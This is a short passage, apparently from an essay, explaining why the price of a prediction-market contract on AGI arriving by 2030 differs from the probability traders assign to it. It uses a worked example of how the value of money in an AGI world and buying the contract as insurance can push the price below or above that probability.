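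Even a market on AGI itself wouldn't directly give the probability that AGI arrives. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030, and traders think a dollar will be worth half as much to them if it does. Ignoring interest, a trader who gives AGI a one in three chance would pay only 20 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would put her forecast at 20% instead of 33%. The error can also go the other way, since someone who expects AGI to take her job might pay more than 33 cents for the contract as insurance.
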